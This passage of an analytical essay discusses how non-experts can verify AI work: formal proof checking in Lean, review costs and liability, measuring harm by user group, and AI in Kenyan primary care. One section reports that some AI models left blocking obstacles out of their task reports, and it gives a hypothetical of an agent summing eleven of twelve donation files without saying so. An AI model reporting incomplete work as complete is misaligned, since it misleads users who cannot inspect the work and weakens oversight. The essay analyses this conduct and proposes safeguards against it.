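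Experts depend on such checks too. A talk notice posted by Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes an OpenAI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that came with a Lean version but whose written account mathematicians find hard to read. Yuen partly solved another problem in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI proof of that problem is correct, citing a reported Lean version, without having studied the proof yet.

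Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Lean's basic type for counting numbers has no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 in that type. Suppose a programmer uses it to define a customer's balance as deposits minus withdrawals. Lean would accept a proof that the balance never falls below zero, but customers could still withdraw more than they had.

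Ahuja had the same kind of problem. One answer key classified a client as large enough to meet certain legal thresholds, although the client's figures fell just short. Two models lost marks for classifying the client correctly, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

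Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof, and one expert can do it for everybody. Machine checking therefore suits non-experts well when many of them need the same guarantee. A bank could pay a specialist to define "no overdrafts" correctly, then check every program its staff create with AI against that definition.

No program can fully check most office work. In an essay on a University of Hong Kong website, Fahn and Li argue that strategy, policy analysis and much of software design depend on context and judgement, which nobody can specify completely in advance. They also warn that people check less carefully when they believe a system has already checked the work. A green tick from a program that has tested only the arithmetic could therefore make a reader less likely to question the assumptions.

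Their main example doesn't fully fit the argument. Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that cited nonexistent papers, but a program can look up whether a paper exists. Many documents that need human judgement as a whole contain parts that software can check, such as references, totals and dates. Automating those checks would leave reviewers more time for the rest, though they would need to know exactly which parts the software had covered.

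Fahn and Li also worry that firms will reshape jobs around whatever is easy to measure. A firm might replace open-ended advice with standard forms because a program can verify a form. That could make AI safer for non-experts, but the forms might not suit unusual cases.

### When the AI's own report is the only evidence

AI agents now carry out long tasks and then report what they did, and a user who can't inspect the work has little to rely on except that report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. The new models did about as well as the predecessor on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

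Suppose a charity asks an agent to add up a year's donations from twelve monthly files, but the July file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports a total of £52,000. A treasurer who knows that the charity usually raises about £60,000 would wonder why the total is so low, but a new volunteer would probably put it in the annual report. Every donation in the total is real and the sum is correct, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem.

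If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the volunteer could have asked a colleague for it. Knowing what to do about a reported obstacle often takes much less expertise than discovering an unreported one. Honest reports therefore help non-experts more than they help experts, who have other ways to discover problems.

OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Organisations that use the models in other products could write similar instructions once for all their users. Ordinary software could also keep a separate record of what the agent did. A program that listed the twelve files requested and the eleven opened would show that one had not been opened, whatever the agent reported.

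### Who pays for the check

Human review is the most flexible option and usually the most expensive. It can cost more than planned because reviewers may do the whole job again. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI that graded exams tended to grade every exam themselves and compare the results, which removed the efficiency gain. After discussion, they suggested focusing on cases where the AI was more likely to be wrong or an error would matter most, such as unusual answers and failing grades.

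Suppose a company sells an AI tool that prepares tax returns for self-employed people. One return in 50 contains an error that costs the customer a $400 penalty, so the average loss is $8 per return. An expert review costs $10, so reviewing every return would cost more than the penalties it prevents. But if the company can use confidence scores to find the half of returns that contain 90% of the errors, reviewing only that half costs $5 per return, averaged over all returns, and prevents $7.20 in penalties. This assumes the expert catches every error in the returns reviewed.

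As in the economy-wide model, the company has little reason to pay for this review if the customers bear the penalties. It could offer review as a $5 extra, but customers who can't judge a tax return don't know how much they need it. Making the company liable for the penalties would solve this problem, because spending $5 on review would then save it $7.20. Inside a firm, managers can instead reward people for catching errors, if those people know enough to find them.

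Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians at Penda kept full responsibility for their patients, and that Kenya's medical device regulator considered the tool outside its remit. Legal responsibility didn't move to the company that supplied the model. This arrangement is defensible for a tool that only comments on a trained clinician's decisions, but it would be much harder to defend for a chatbot that advises patients directly, because patients are less able than anyone else involved to find its mistakes.

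Liability works best when the loss is visible and easy to trace. A tax penalty arrives with a letter explaining the error, and anyone can confirm that a paper Deloitte cited doesn't exist. A Kenyan shopkeeper whose profits fell 10% after following AI advice would find it almost impossible to prove that the advice caused the loss. Liability therefore protects people least where bad advice is hardest to recognise. If it is strict enough, it may also lead companies to stop serving customers who are expensive to protect.

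### Measuring effects by user group

An organisation can find out whether AI is harming its weaker users without waiting for a lawsuit. It could offer the tool to a random half of its users first, compare the two halves separately for weaker and stronger users, and plant a few harmless errors in the tool's output to see who catches them. An overall average can hide harm to weaker users, as it did for weaker owners in the Kenyan business trial.

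Comparing AI's effects on novices and experts takes more people than most pilots include. If half the users are novices and half are experts, the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. If a pilot with 200 users finds no significant difference between the groups, that may be very weak evidence that none exists.

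Group averages can hide harm too. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes a three-month randomised trial with patent attorneys. Senior lawyers who had used AI showed better judgement afterwards than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them scored high and more scored low. A law firm that looked only at the juniors' average would conclude that AI had not affected their skills, and would miss the people who needed help.

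Penda tracked individual officers. By the end of the first study, the tenth of officers who responded best to warnings left almost none unresolved. Those who responded worst had started to lose their earlier gains. Korom and colleagues think this may be because they had stopped engaging with the tool. The overall figures were still much better than at the start, so managers who looked only at those would not have known whom to coach.

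### The cost of withholding AI

Giving AI only to people who can check it would exclude many who have no expert to ask, even though it would avoid many of these problems. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* adds that many health workers there, especially in marginalised areas, have no regular access to an experienced mentor. If they had to wait for a doctor to supervise their use of AI, they could wait decades.

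An error-prone AI can be better than no AI. Suppose a health worker without AI mistreats 30 of every 100 patients. With AI, the worker avoids 12 of those mistakes but makes four new ones by following bad advice. Patients are better off overall, because 22 get the wrong treatment instead of 30. A rule that banned any tool whose errors the user couldn't catch would prevent the four new mistakes but allow the 12 old ones.

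How strong this argument is depends on what people would do without AI. In the Oxford trial, people who could use their normal sources, often the NHS website, named relevant conditions more often than people with a chatbot. Many of the Kenyan business owners probably had no adviser, yet the weaker ones did better without the AI than with it. Lack of access to an expert is therefore a reason to look for a useful tool, but it doesn't show that a particular tool will help.

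The evidence from Penda favors deployment over prohibition, but not strongly. The tool was cheap, and experts judged that it improved decisions. The later trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and any short-term benefit was probably modest. The trial also took place in a network of urban clinics that already audited its clinicians' work. A Devex opinion piece argues that AI could help close the gap in African primary care, but questions whether AI's supporters are honest about how much remains to be done.

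Clinics with less support may have more errors for an AI alert tool to catch, but fewer people to coach staff or notice when an alert is wrong. A health ministry could start with those clinics, introduce the tool at half of them chosen at random, and compare deaths and hospital admissions as well as errors in the notes. The other half would get the tool later if it proved useful.
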